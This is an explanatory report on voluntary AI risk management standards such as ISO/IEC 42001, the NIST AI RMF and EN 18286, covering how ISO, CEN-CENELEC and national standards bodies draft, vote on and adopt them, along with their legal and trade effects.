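# Voluntary AI Risk Management Standards and the Role of National Standards Bodies

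## What is an AI risk management standard, and in what sense is it voluntary?

An AI risk management standard is a published document that sets out how an organisation should find, judge and reduce the harm its AI systems could do. Committees of experts write these standards, and a standards body approves them. Internationally, that body is usually ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, working with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In Europe, the bodies are CEN and CENELEC, which run a joint committee on AI. The standards are voluntary in the sense that no company has to follow one unless something outside the document, such as a law or a contract, requires it.

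### What counts as a standard

The European Union's general law on standards, *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted "for repeated or continuous application, with which compliance is not compulsory". The consolidated text of December 2024 keeps that wording (European Union, 2024). The ISO and IEC definition, given under *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, also requires the document to rest on consensus and allows it to contain guidelines as well as rules. So a standard can consist of requirements that an auditor can check one by one, or of advice, which nobody can really pass or fail.

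Much of the recent activity in this field comes from one law, the EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and, among those it permits, places the strictest requirements on high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Those requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law, partly because the supporting standards were late.

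Four documents matter most:

- NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), or NIST AI RMF, is a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for organisations of any size and sector.
- ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation runs its work with AI.
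- EN 18286 specifies the quality management system that the AI Act demands of providers of high-risk systems (the organisations that develop such systems, or have them developed, and market them under their own name).
- prEN 18228, which CEN and CENELEC circulated as *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), is the draft of a European standard for managing the risks an AI system poses to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

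Only ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 are standards today in the EU's sense. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced EN 18286 as the first standard published in support of the AI Act. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the European Commission published a decision on it in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The risk management standard is still a draft. Its cover carries a warning that it is not a European Standard, and the German standards body was still taking public comments on it until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

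The NIST AI RMF differs from the other standards because no standards body adopted it. NIST, a government agency, published the framework itself after consulting widely, and its *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes the process as "consensus-driven". NIST observes the distinction in its newer "Zero Drafts" pilot, where it collects comments, writes a preliminary text and then plans to hand it to a standards organisation, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026). The framework still belongs in the same discussion because a lawmaker or a judge can refer to it as easily as to an ISO document.

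### Laws, guidance, policies and pledges

ANSI's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) notes that people often confuse standards with regulations, which world trade law separates. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a "standard" is voluntary and a "technical regulation" is mandatory. Both can cover the same subject, but a company may lawfully ignore only the standard.

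Guidance from a regulator is harder to tell apart from a standard because it too is usually optional. The difference is that a standard is written by a committee that includes companies and other interested parties, while guidance is written by the regulator itself to explain how to comply. For example, the 2026 amendment to the AI Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines by August 2027 on how makers of products that contain AI can include the Act's checks in their existing risk and quality systems.

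The European Commission has endorsed a code of practice for general-purpose AI models and describes such codes as voluntary tools to help industry comply with the law. They serve much the same practical purpose as a European standard but do not carry the presumption of conformity, a legal advantage under which authorities assume that anyone who follows certain standards has met the law.

A company's own AI policy needs no outside approval. The company writes it, decides what counts as compliance and can change it at any time. A voluntary pledge is a public promise, often made by several companies together at a government's invitation. Breaking a pledge may embarrass a company, but pledges tend to be short and general, so an auditor would find little in them to check. A company can also adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as its internal policy or publicly pledge to follow the NIST AI RMF, but doing so does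 not change what kind of document either one is.

### The risk management cycle

The method in the AI documents comes from older work on risk. The usual reference is ISO 31000, a guideline that sets out a process for any organisation and any kind of risk (ISO, 2018). ISO/IEC 23894 applies the same steps to AI and maps them onto the AI system life cycle, according to the summary in iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024).

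A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, would decide what its risk assessment will cover and how much risk it will accept before looking at any particular danger. It has to decide this early because, if it set its limits after seeing the results, it would be tempted to set them just high enough for the software to pass.

The firm then identifies risks by listing what could go wrong and why. The software might rank women lower because it learned from a decade of biased hiring decisions, or a customer might use it to reject people automatically when the firm meant it only to sort applications. Next, the firm analyses each risk, estimating how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, perhaps by running old applications through the software and comparing the scores of men and women. It evaluates the risk by comparing the estimate with the limits it set at the start.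 If the risk is too high, the firm treats it, for example by retraining the model on different data, requiring a human to review rejections, or dropping the feature.

After release, the firm monitors whether the treatment works and whether customers use the software in unexpected ways, then revisits the earlier steps in light of what it learns. Monitoring matters because safeguards fail. ISO calls a safeguard a "control", and a note to the definition in ISO 31000 warns that controls may not always have the effect people assume. For example, human review of rejections has no effect if the reviewer approves every one without reading it.

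The documents differ on whose risk the firm is managing. ISO 31000 covers the risks that organisations face and defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be a good effect. prEN 18228, from CEN and CENELEC, treats risk as the probability of harm to people together with the severity of that harm, and states that it is not for managing the risks organisations face.

Suppose the ranking software unfairly rejects one applicant in fifty, and almost none of those rejected ever find out. This could be a small risk to the firm's profits and reputation, but it is a large risk to the applicants. A firm using ISO 31000 can include fair treatment of applicants among its objectives, which would make the two approaches similar, but the definition doesn't require this. Two companies can therefore both report that they "manage AI risk" in line with a respected document and mean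 quite different things.

### Processes and products

Under the EU's definition, a technical specification can set requirements for a "product, process, service or system". For AI, the important distinction is between standards for how an organisation works and standards for its products.

A product standard sets requirements for the product itself. For the ranking software, it might set a maximum error rate on a defined test or list the events the software must record in its logs. Someone can check this by examining the software. A process standard sets requirements for how the organisation works, including who is responsible, what it writes down and how often managers carry out reviews. An auditor checks this by reading records and interviewing staff. The most common kind of process standard is the management system standard, which covers an organisation's policies, roles and reviews as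 a whole. ISO 9001, on quality, is the best-known example, and ISO/IEC 42001 is the one for AI.

Process standards are easier to write for a technology that changes every few months, since an instruction like "test before release and keep the results" does not go out of date when a new model arrives. But a company can follow every step and still sell a bad product. A product standard gives the buyer more assurance, but it requires an agreed way to measure the property in question, which may not exist for something like fairness in hiring.

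The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for both kinds of standard. Its request covers ten areas, including system properties such as accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, as well as the provider's quality management. Some of the resulting documents combine the two kinds. EN 18286 covers how a provider organises itself, but the AI Act ties that organisation to individual products. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) contrasts the Act's requirement for design, verification and validation of each AI system with ISO/IEC 42001, which sets process-level requirements and lets the organisation select its controls. The draft risk management standard addresses the dangers of a particular product but prescribes a procedure. It requires the provider to set criteria for acceptable risk and does not fix the acceptable level.

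### What "voluntary" means

A standard that is voluntary as written may not be voluntary in practice for a particular company. ISO cannot fine anyone for ignoring ISO/IEC 42001, and NIST has framed the AI RMF for voluntary use. But others can attach consequences to these documents without changing the text.

The Swiss government's SME Portal tells small businesses in *Quality management according to ISO 9001* that standards are hugely important for product liability, though not in themselves legal in nature. An American law firm, Crowell & Moring, expects something similar for AI. Its *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) advised clients in January 2026 that a voluntary NIST draft on AI and cybersecurity could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. This is a forecast from a firm that sells advice on the subject,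 not a report of decided cases, but the draft could become such a benchmark without any new law.

The main routes are these:

- EU product law can presume that a provider who follows certain European standards meets the legal requirements they cover.
- A statute can offer a defence, or a lighter penalty, to companies that follow a named framework.
- A regulator can use a standard as its yardstick when it investigates whether a company was diligent.
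- A court can consult a standard to decide how careful a reasonable company would have been.
- A buyer, public or private, can demand compliance in a tender or a contract.
- An insurer can make compliance a condition of cover, or charge less for it.

Buyers may well be the most familiar of these to companies. ISO says customers commonly ask for an ISO 9001 certificate in situations such as supplier approval and government tenders. In practice, a small supplier whose largest customer insists on a certificate has less choice than a company that a statute only rewards for complying.

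### Who checks

If anything depends on whether a standard is followed, someone will want proof that it is. Producing that proof is called conformity assessment. ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines it as the process that demonstrates whether a product, service, process, claim, system or person meets the relevant requirements. These may come from a standard, a regulation or a contract. Laboratories usually do the testing, inspection bodies carry out regular checks, such as those fire extinguishers need, and certification bodies issue certificates.

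A company can also assess itself, and this will be common under the AI Act. The Act reserves some assessments for outside bodies that public authorities have designated, but among the uses it lists as high-risk, this currently applies only to biometric systems. The firm with the ranking software would do its own conformity assessment.

ISO defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. Certification can cover a management system, a product or, as IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) explains, a person's skills. A certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system, not any one piece of software. ISO itself does not certify anyone, and "ISO-certified" loosely means that another company has audited the holder against an ISO standard. ISO 31000, for example, cannot be used for certification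 because it contains only guidance (ISO, 2018).

Accreditation is a check that a certification body is competent and follows international rules. The national accreditation body of the country where the certificate is issued usually carries out this check. For AI management systems, the rules include ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025 to add AI-specific requirements to the general ones for auditors.

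BSI, the British Standards Institution, is the UK's national standards body. It publishes the British edition of ISO/IEC 42001 and also certifies companies to the standard. The British and Dutch national accreditation bodies, UKAS and RvA, accredited it to do so, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*. BSI names KPMG Australia among the businesses it has certified. It has warned of a "wild west" of unchecked AI auditors, which may be a fair description, but BSI has a commercial interest here because it sells accredited certification.

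Accreditation is voluntary in most countries. ISO recommends that customers look for it but adds that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. Two certificates to the same standard can therefore rest on different amounts of scrutiny. A buyer can check for accreditation by asking the national accreditation body or searching a public database called IAF CertSearch. The database is named after the International Accreditation Forum, which ceased operations on 1 January 2026. A new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, has taken over its role as the international authority on accreditation.

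## How is a standard proposed, drafted and approved?

ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI, took about three years and four months to write and approve. It was developed by SC 42, the AI subcommittee that ISO and IEC run jointly. The members of SC 42 are countries, each represented by its national standards body. Individual experts write the text, and the countries decide whether it becomes a standard, with one vote each regardless of size. A country can join as a P-member, which takes an active part, or as an O-member, which mostly observes.

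The ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026) set out the procedure. ISO and IEC used to add separate supplements to their shared rules. A single edition replaced the shared rules and the supplements on 5 October 2026, as *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (Rossi, 2026) had announced. ISO/IEC 42001 was developed under the older rules, which had the same stages.

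| Stage | Who writes | Who comments or votes | Time allowed now | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The proposer, often with a first draft | P-members vote | 12 weeks | Project dates from 26 August 2020 |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group | The experts comment among themselves | No fixed period | After August 2020 |
| Committee draft | The same experts | P-members and O-members comment | 8 to 16 weeks | Before November 2022 |
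| Enquiry draft | The same experts | All national bodies comment and vote | 12 weeks | Draft of 9 November 2022 |
| Final draft | The committee's secretariat and editors | All national bodies vote | 6 weeks | 6 October to 1 December 2023 |
| Publication | ISO and IEC staff correct errors | Nobody | 6 weeks | 18 December 2023 |
| Review | A subgroup or the secretariat recommends | The committee decides | Within 5 years for a first edition | Probably by the end of 2028 |

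Most of these dates come from *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a page on the AI Standards Hub, a British website that tracks AI standards. The final ballot dates are on the cover of the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023).

### Proposing and drafting

A national body can propose a new standard, as can the committee's secretariat, another committee or certain international organisations that work with the committee. The proposer must name a project leader and supply at least an outline of the text. A proposal for a management system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, also needs a separate justification.

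Two-thirds of the P-members voting must then approve the project. In a committee with 17 or more P-members, at least five of those in favour must also promise to send experts. This second condition stops a committee from taking on work that its members support but too few will help with. A country that votes against the project must give a reason, or its vote does not count.

The experts who draft the standard come mainly from the countries that promised to provide them. Outside organisations with "liaison" status, such as industry associations and professional societies, can also send people, who can argue for changes but have no vote. The Directives require the project leader to set aside any national position, though compliance is probably hard to check.

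Once the experts agree on a working draft, it goes to the whole committee as a committee draft. This stage is the main chance for countries to change the technical content. It may take several rounds, and the committee has to respond to every comment. The leadership can skip the stage if the experts already agree and skipping it would not harm the quality of the text. ISO/IEC 42001 seems to have gone through this stage, since BSI's catalogue lists a committee draft among the related documents.

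Writing took up most of the project. About 26 of its 40 months had passed before the enquiry draft appeared.

### Consensus is not unanimity

A committee draft can move on to the enquiry ballot when the P-members reach consensus. ISO and IEC define this as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus also requires an effort to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Unanimity is a much stricter test, which CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines as the "absence of negative votes".

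Suppose 28 countries accept a draft and two object to its definition of an AI incident. The chair decides whether there is consensus, which does not require unanimity. The chair first considers whether the two countries represent an important part of the interests concerned. If they do not, the chair records the objection and work continues. If they do, the chair must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but the draft can proceed even if this fails, because the Directives state that sustained opposition is not a veto.

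This gives the leadership a lot of discretion, because it decides whose interests matter and whether their opposition is serious enough. Objectors can appeal. In doubtful cases the chair can also call a vote, and approval by two-thirds of the P-members voting may be enough.

Committees often agree unanimously on smaller matters. *Resolutions from the 7th and 11th October 2024 JTC 1/SC 42 Plenary* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024) records that the committee passed its resolutions unanimously except where the minutes note otherwise. One resolution set up a joint working group with ISO's committee on conformity assessment, which is easier to agree on than what the group should write.

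### Counting the votes

At the enquiry stage, the draft goes to every national body, including those that have taken no part in the committee. National bodies consult in their own countries before they vote. BSI published the British consultation draft, *BS ISO/IEC 42001. Information Technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2022), on 14 November 2022, and anyone with a free account could comment. The AI Standards Hub gave the deadline as 2 January 2023 in a notice and 10 January on another page, so commenters had seven or eight weeks, including the Christmas holidays.

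A country can vote yes, vote no or abstain. It cannot vote yes on condition that the committee changes something. The draft passes only if it meets both of these tests:

- At least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour.
- No more than one-quarter of all votes cast are against.

Abstentions do not count, and neither do votes against that come without technical comments. The same rule applies to the final ballot.

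Suppose 30 P-members vote on a draft and nobody else does, with 21 in favour and 9 against. The votes in favour make up 70% of the total, which is above the two-thirds needed to pass the first test. But the votes against make up 30%, which fails the second test, so the draft is rejected.

The two-thirds test is redundant when only P-members vote, because a draft with no more than a quarter of the votes against it must have at least three-quarters in favour. The test can change the result when other countries also vote. If P-members split 19 to 10 in favour and another 11 countries all vote yes, only 10 of the 40 votes are against, which is exactly the permitted quarter. The draft still fails because only 65.5% of the P-members' votes are in favour. Countries outside the committee can therefore help to block a draft, but they cannot get one approved if more than a third of the P-members' votes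 are against it.

Small changes can reverse a result. If two of the nine objectors in the first example abstained, the vote would be 21 to 7 and the draft would pass, with exactly 25% against. It would also pass if all nine still voted no but six O-members voted yes, since 9 of 36 is also 25%. A country with mild objections can therefore affect the result by choosing whether to vote no or abstain. The Directives encourage abstention where a country lacks expert input or agreement at home.

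When two committees write a standard together, only the P-members of the lead committee count towards the two-thirds test, according to a Japanese Standards Association (JSA) summary of a 2026 ruling by ISO's technical management board. Both committees must still reach consensus before the enquiry ballot. The ruling could matter for SC 42's joint work on how to assess AI systems, because the lead committee will have more control over the outcome.

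If the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes, it can go straight to publication. If it passes but the working group wants to make technical changes in response to comments, the revised text needs another vote. If it fails, the committee can revise it, turn it into a less demanding kind of document or drop it.

ISO/IEC 42001 went to a final ballot eleven months after the enquiry draft. Countries had eight weeks to vote, two more than the new rules allow. At this stage they can only approve or reject the text, and any comments are held until the next review. ISO and IEC published the standard 17 days after voting closed. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2023) lists a target publication date of 26 August 2023, so the standard was nearly four months late.

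That delay is not long for this kind of work, but ISO and IEC now automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final approval stage within 36 months, unless the committee obtains its one extension of up to 12 months. Voting on the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 opened after more than 37 months. Even small changes can take this long. In April 2024, SC 42 allowed 36 months for an amendment to its AI terminology standard, with publication due in October 2026 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024).

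### Review, and quicker alternatives

Every published standard has a "stability date", the year through which users can expect it to stay the same. For a first edition, this can be at most five years away. Before then, the committee has to confirm, change or withdraw the standard. If it confirms the standard, the next stability date can be up to 12 years away, which seems very long for anything about AI. But the committee can start a revision earlier. In ISO's list of SC 42 projects, for example, a document on assessing machine learning classifiers is marked for revision, and a draft covering more kinds of task is at the enquiry stage.

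A committee that cannot wait three years can publish a Technical Specification, which may contain requirements but needs no enquiry ballot, only approval by two-thirds of the P-members voting. It can also publish a Publicly Available Specification, which needs only a simple majority but expires after six years unless the committee converts it into another type of document. Both are quicker because fewer countries have to agree, so they are also weaker evidence of international support.

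### The European procedure

The European AI standards come from JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. As in SC 42, experts draft the text and the chair judges whether there is consensus. The draft then goes to the national members for a 12-week public enquiry, which includes a vote. The committee decides what to do about each comment and prepares a final text, on which the members hold an eight-week formal vote. The committee can skip the formal vote if the enquiry result was positive and no technical changes followed. These are the ordinary rules in the internal regulations of CEN-CENELEC (2026), but CEN and CENELEC have shortened the procedure for some of the late standards under the AI Act.

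The main difference from ISO is that CEN and CENELEC give larger countries more weight in votes. In CEN, a European standard needs at least 55% of the votes cast, from countries that together have at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted. CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes and at least 71% of the weighted votes, with each country's weight set by a fixed table. Abstentions do not count in either organisation. Each JTC 21 project follows the rules of whichever organisation leads it.

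Under CEN's rules, a vote of 21 to 9 would easily pass the first test, with 70% in favour. The outcome would then depend on the populations of the nine countries that object. The draft would pass if they had 10% of the total population between them, but fail if they included a few of the largest countries and had 40%.

CEN and CENELEC count the votes twice for work requested by the European Commission, including the standards supporting the AI Act. One count includes all members, and the other includes only "blue-type" members, broadly the national bodies of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). A British vote therefore counts only in the first. CEN's *Voting policy* explains that the change was necessary to comply with a 2022 EU regulation, and CEN-CENELEC (2023) applied it to decisions launched from 10 July 2023.

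In practice, the second count decides, because a draft that passes it is adopted even if it fails among the members as a whole. If a draft passes among the members as a whole but fails the second count, the technical board of CEN or CENELEC looks for a consensus. If it finds none, the blue-type members decide by another weighted vote. Countries outside the European Economic Area can therefore influence these standards through drafting and comments, but they cannot outvote those inside it.

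### How an ISO text becomes a European one

Before CEN and CENELEC write a standard, their rules require them to check whether an international text would do, or whether ISO or IEC could develop one. The Vienna Agreement of 1991 governs this cooperation between CEN and ISO, and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 does the same for CENELEC and IEC. Under these agreements, the international committee can draft the standard, with the European members voting in parallel. CEN and CENELEC can also adopt an international standard after it is published, as JTC 21 chose to do with ISO/IEC 42001.

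JTC 21 sent the existing text of ISO/IEC 42001 to a European enquiry on 20 November 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*. The European process could begin at the enquiry stage because the text was already written. CEN and CENELEC leave the later review of such a text to ISO and IEC. Adoption alone does not give an international standard any special status under the AI Act.

### NIST drafts without a vote

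NIST's procedure is much simpler. The agency writes a draft, often after a workshop, asks the public for comments, decides which to accept, and publishes the result without a vote by countries or members.

Two recent NIST projects show how this works. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents with more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities. In November it published a report on their views, which it plans to use when updating its guidelines, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). (The bulletin uses "SI" for "super intelligence".) A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on machine learning systems, which is open for comment until 18 December 2026.

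NIST's process is quicker than ISO's and makes it clear who is responsible for the text. But a company or foreign government that dislikes a NIST draft can only submit comments, whereas at ISO enough objectors can stop a draft. NIST is also part of the US government, which can influence what it works on. The incident workshop, for instance, followed a federal directive.

NIST has been trying to combine the two approaches in its "Zero Drafts" pilot, announced in March 2025. NIST says it was often told that AI standards need to come out faster and draw on a wider range of people, two aims that are hard to meet together. Under the pilot, people who would never join a standards committee can influence NIST's draft before it goes to a committee, and the committee can work from that draft instead of writing its own from scratch.

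NIST proposed four topics and chose two. In July 2026 it released a full draft on one, the documentation of AI datasets and models, and took comments until 16 September. The other, on testing and evaluation, was still an outline at the end of July. Neither had entered the formal standards process by then.

The documentation draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), contains templates that a company could fill in when it publishes a dataset or model. It leaves out whole AI systems because NIST considers the practice of documenting them less mature. The draft follows ISO's style, with "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It explains that "shall" marks what a company must do to claim that it follows the document, and does not signal a regulation.

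Once the draft is final, NIST will send it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. INCITS/AI would then have to propose it to SC 42, which would have to accept it by the usual two-thirds vote and find enough countries willing to send experts. After that, NIST would be "just one voice among many", as Amironesei and Dunietz put it. NIST plans the same process for the draft on testing.

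A good first draft could save a lot of time, since writing was most of the work on ISO/IEC 42001, but countries would still have to agree on the text. ISO's default comment and voting periods alone add up to 38 weeks, and the committee also needs time between them to address the comments.

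## What powers do national standards bodies have, and how do they differ between countries?

A national standards body controls what its country contributes to an international standard and what it publishes at home, but it has almost no power over companies. The basic tasks are much the same everywhere, and countries differ mainly in how far the government directs the work. In China, ministries plan which standards the country needs, while in the United States a private organisation holds the seat at ISO.

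### From choosing experts to selling the text

A company or university without liaison status can join SC 42's working groups only through its national body, which decides which experts to register and can remove them. In its *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42*, the Bureau of Indian Standards kept one academic because he had replied that he would help amend the AI terminology standard, and marked another expert for removal because he had left the organisation he was registered with.

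The national standards body also runs a mirror committee, the group of experts that decides the country's comments and votes. Luxembourg's has 28 delegates and follows both SC 42 and JTC 21, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). In July 2026, SC 42 had 48 standards under development and JTC 21 had 35. A committee of 28 people probably can't read all of those drafts closely, so small countries have to choose which ones to work on.

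The national standards body then casts the country's vote. After ISO and IEC publish a standard, the body can adopt the text unchanged, adopt it with changes or ignore it. If it adopts the text unchanged, it usually keeps the international number and adds a national prefix, as in BS ISO/IEC 42001, the British edition.

Finally, national standards bodies sell the standards. CEN and CENELEC give their members the exclusive right to publish and distribute European standards. The body that runs a country's committee therefore earns money from the standards its committee produces, which gives it a reason to favour new ones whether or not users need them.

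### What European members must do

ISO does not require its members to adopt its standards, but CEN and CENELEC require their members to adopt theirs. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), each member must give every European standard the status of a national standard, normally within six months, and withdraw any conflicting national standard. The member can translate the text but cannot alter its technical content. If the standard offers options, the user chooses among them, so a national body cannot pick one for the whole country.

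A national body might already sell its own quality management standard for AI developers, with lighter record-keeping requirements than EN 18286. If the two conflict, the body must withdraw its own standard, even if local companies prefer it and even if the body voted against the European one.

Members outside the European Economic Area can decline to adopt a standard only if they did not vote for it, the European Commission requested it, and it passed only on the votes of members inside the area.

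Members also accept a duty, called standstill, not to publish a new or revised national standard that could undermine a European one. Standstill normally begins when CEN or CENELEC adopts the project, before any text exists, and lasts until they withdraw the finished standard. It applies only within the defined scope of that project, so a national body can still write an AI standard on a subject that no European project covers.

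EU law imposes a similar duty for standards that the Commission has requested. CEN's *Standstill* explains that this legal duty also covers Technical Specifications, which CEN's own rules normally leave out. The legal duty does not apply when a government asks its national body to draft a specification for a technical regulation, so governments keep some freedom to have competing standards written, even though national bodies have given up most of their own freedom to write them.

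Standstill also allows a member to publish an ISO or IEC standard unchanged if no European standard exists yet, provided that it notifies the technical board and adopts the European version when one is published. Members can therefore sell national editions of ISO/IEC 42001 while JTC 21 is still processing the European one.

### Europe: private bodies with state recognition

DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France are private associations. The German government recognised DIN as the national body in a 1975 contract, and a 2009 French decree gives AFNOR its public-interest role. BSI operates under a Royal Charter and an agreement with the British government. Each EU country tells the European Commission which body represents it.

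Not every European standards body is private. CEN's *2025 Report to the European Commission* (2025) describes Luxembourg's as a public administration with no outside interests represented at policy level. Croatia's economy ministry nominates three members of the national body's administrative board, and a government minister appoints the board of Ireland's. All of them have the same duties towards European standards.

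BSI stayed in CEN after Brexit, so it is still bound by CEN's rules, though no longer by the EU regulation on standards. CEN's rules require BSI to publish the standards that support the EU AI Act as British standards, subject to the exception for members outside the European Economic Area. A British company can buy such a standard from BSI even though the AI Act is not British law, but following the standard gives it no presumption of conformity under British law.

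### The United States: ANSI has the vote, NIST does the research

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private non-profit organisation that represents the United States in ISO and IEC. It accredits organisations that write standards but does not write them itself. One of these organisations is INCITS, whose committee INCITS/AI is the American mirror committee for SC 42.

NIST, the government agency, has no vote in SC 42. It researches measurement and testing and sends staff to standards committees as experts. It also coordinates how federal agencies use standards, a job the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 gave it.

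The same act requires federal agencies to use "voluntary consensus" bodies' standards when they need technical standards. An agency can make an exception if using such a standard would be illegal or impractical, but it must then explain why to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, explains how agencies should apply the rule. To qualify, a body must be open to interested parties, balance their interests, follow due process, allow appeals and work by consensus.

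For example, an agency that wants the suppliers of its hiring software to have a system for managing AI should consider whether ISO/IEC 42001 would meet its needs before writing its own requirements. The agency could decide that the standard is impractical for its purpose, perhaps because the agency needs a test of the software itself. The act gives no such preference to the NIST AI RMF, since NIST alone decides on the text. Agencies can still use the framework, but they need another reason to do so.

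Neither the act nor the circular requires private companies to follow a standard, but both give companies a reason to help write one, because federal agencies may later use it in their rules or purchasing.

American governments have traditionally left standards to industry, though this has been changing. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), from the United States Studies Centre in Australia, describes a shift among Western governments towards strategies that seek standards reflecting their values and interests. The 2023 American strategy still aimed to increase both private and public participation.

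### China: the state plans, companies draft

The Standardization Administration of China, part of the state market regulator, represents China at ISO. The country's Standardization Law distinguishes two main kinds of national standard. Mandatory standards, marked GB, are meant for matters such as health, safety and national security, and nobody may make, sell or import a product that fails to meet them. Recommended standards, marked GB/T, are voluntary for companies.

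China uses a mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content. In March 2025, four agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China issued measures that require labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The measures took effect on 1 September 2025, along with the mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, which sets out how to add labels that users can see or hear and hidden labels in a file's metadata. A company covered by GB 45438 has to use the method in the standard, whereas a European provider can ignore a harmonised standard and prove by other means that it meets the law.

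China's GB/T standards are less voluntary than their label suggests. New America's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (2018) observed that officials could audit companies against Chinese standards that were not formally binding, and that these standards often filled in the details of laws. SESEC, the office of a European standards expert posted to China, gives a newer example in its *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). The report describes three recommended standards on large AI models that China developed to support its existing rules on synthetic content and generative AI.

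A third kind of document, marked GB/Z, gives technical guidance. Experts told SESEC's observers that the new guidance on AI agents could later become a recommended standard or even a mandatory one. A company might sensibly follow it before then.

In 2024, government guidelines from the industry ministry set targets of at least 50 new national and sector standards by 2026 and participation in at least 20 international ones. Between July and December 2025, the planned system grew from 280 standards to 344. SESEC reports elsewhere that a national coordinating group plans the system and assigns subjects to committees. Companies still do much of the drafting. Alibaba Cloud and Huawei are prominent, while Siemens was the only foreign company involved in the first two standards on large models.

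China has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a recommended standard, but it does not always adopt international standards. Its 2025 standard on assessing AI risk management, GB/T 46347, follows the process in ISO/IEC 23894 but adds a Chinese model for grading risks. Experts from Alibaba Cloud are helping to write SC 42's specification on the risks of generative AI and drafting a national standard on the same subject. They plan to use the international framework but change so much of the technical content that the national standard would not count as an adoption. According to SESEC, many Chinese experts wanted to publish the national version first.

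### Australia: adopting the text unchanged

Standards Australia, a private non-profit company, adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without changes in early 2024 as AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023. In September 2024, the Australian government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which drew on ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF. Despite its name, this was government guidance, and it was replaced with shorter guidance a year later. AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023 stayed in place because Standards Australia controls its own catalogue.

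A country that adopts international standards unchanged has to influence them before they are published. Australia seems to understand this. The United States Studies Centre found that Australia sat on all four of the main governing and technical management boards of ISO and IEC in 2024, which is stronger representation than its share of technical posts would suggest.

### Why trade law makes international standards matter

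The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives governments a legal reason to pay attention to the standards SC 42 publishes. Article 2.4 requires a government to base its technical regulations on relevant international standards that exist or are nearly complete, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim.

Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows a relevant international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, although another country can try to prove otherwise. The presumption only covers regulations with aims that the agreement names, which are national security, preventing deception, and protecting health, safety or the environment. A safety rule for AI in surgical robots would easily fit these aims, but a rule against discrimination by hiring software would be much harder to fit.

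The agreement does not list the bodies whose standards count as international. In 2000, the WTO committee responsible for it adopted six principles for developing them: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. Two disputes have since made the test clearer:

- In *EC – Sardines* (2002), the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a standard can count even without proof that its members reached consensus. The country bringing the complaint must show that the standard would be effective and appropriate for the other country's aims.
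- In *US – Tuna II* (2012), it ruled that the body behind a standard must be open to at least all WTO members. An agreement on protecting dolphins failed because countries needed an invitation to join.

SC 42's standards would probably pass the openness test, since countries can join through ISO or IEC. The NIST AI RMF would fail because it comes from one government, and so would a purely European standard such as EN 18286. According to ISO, the WTO is in liaison with SC 42.

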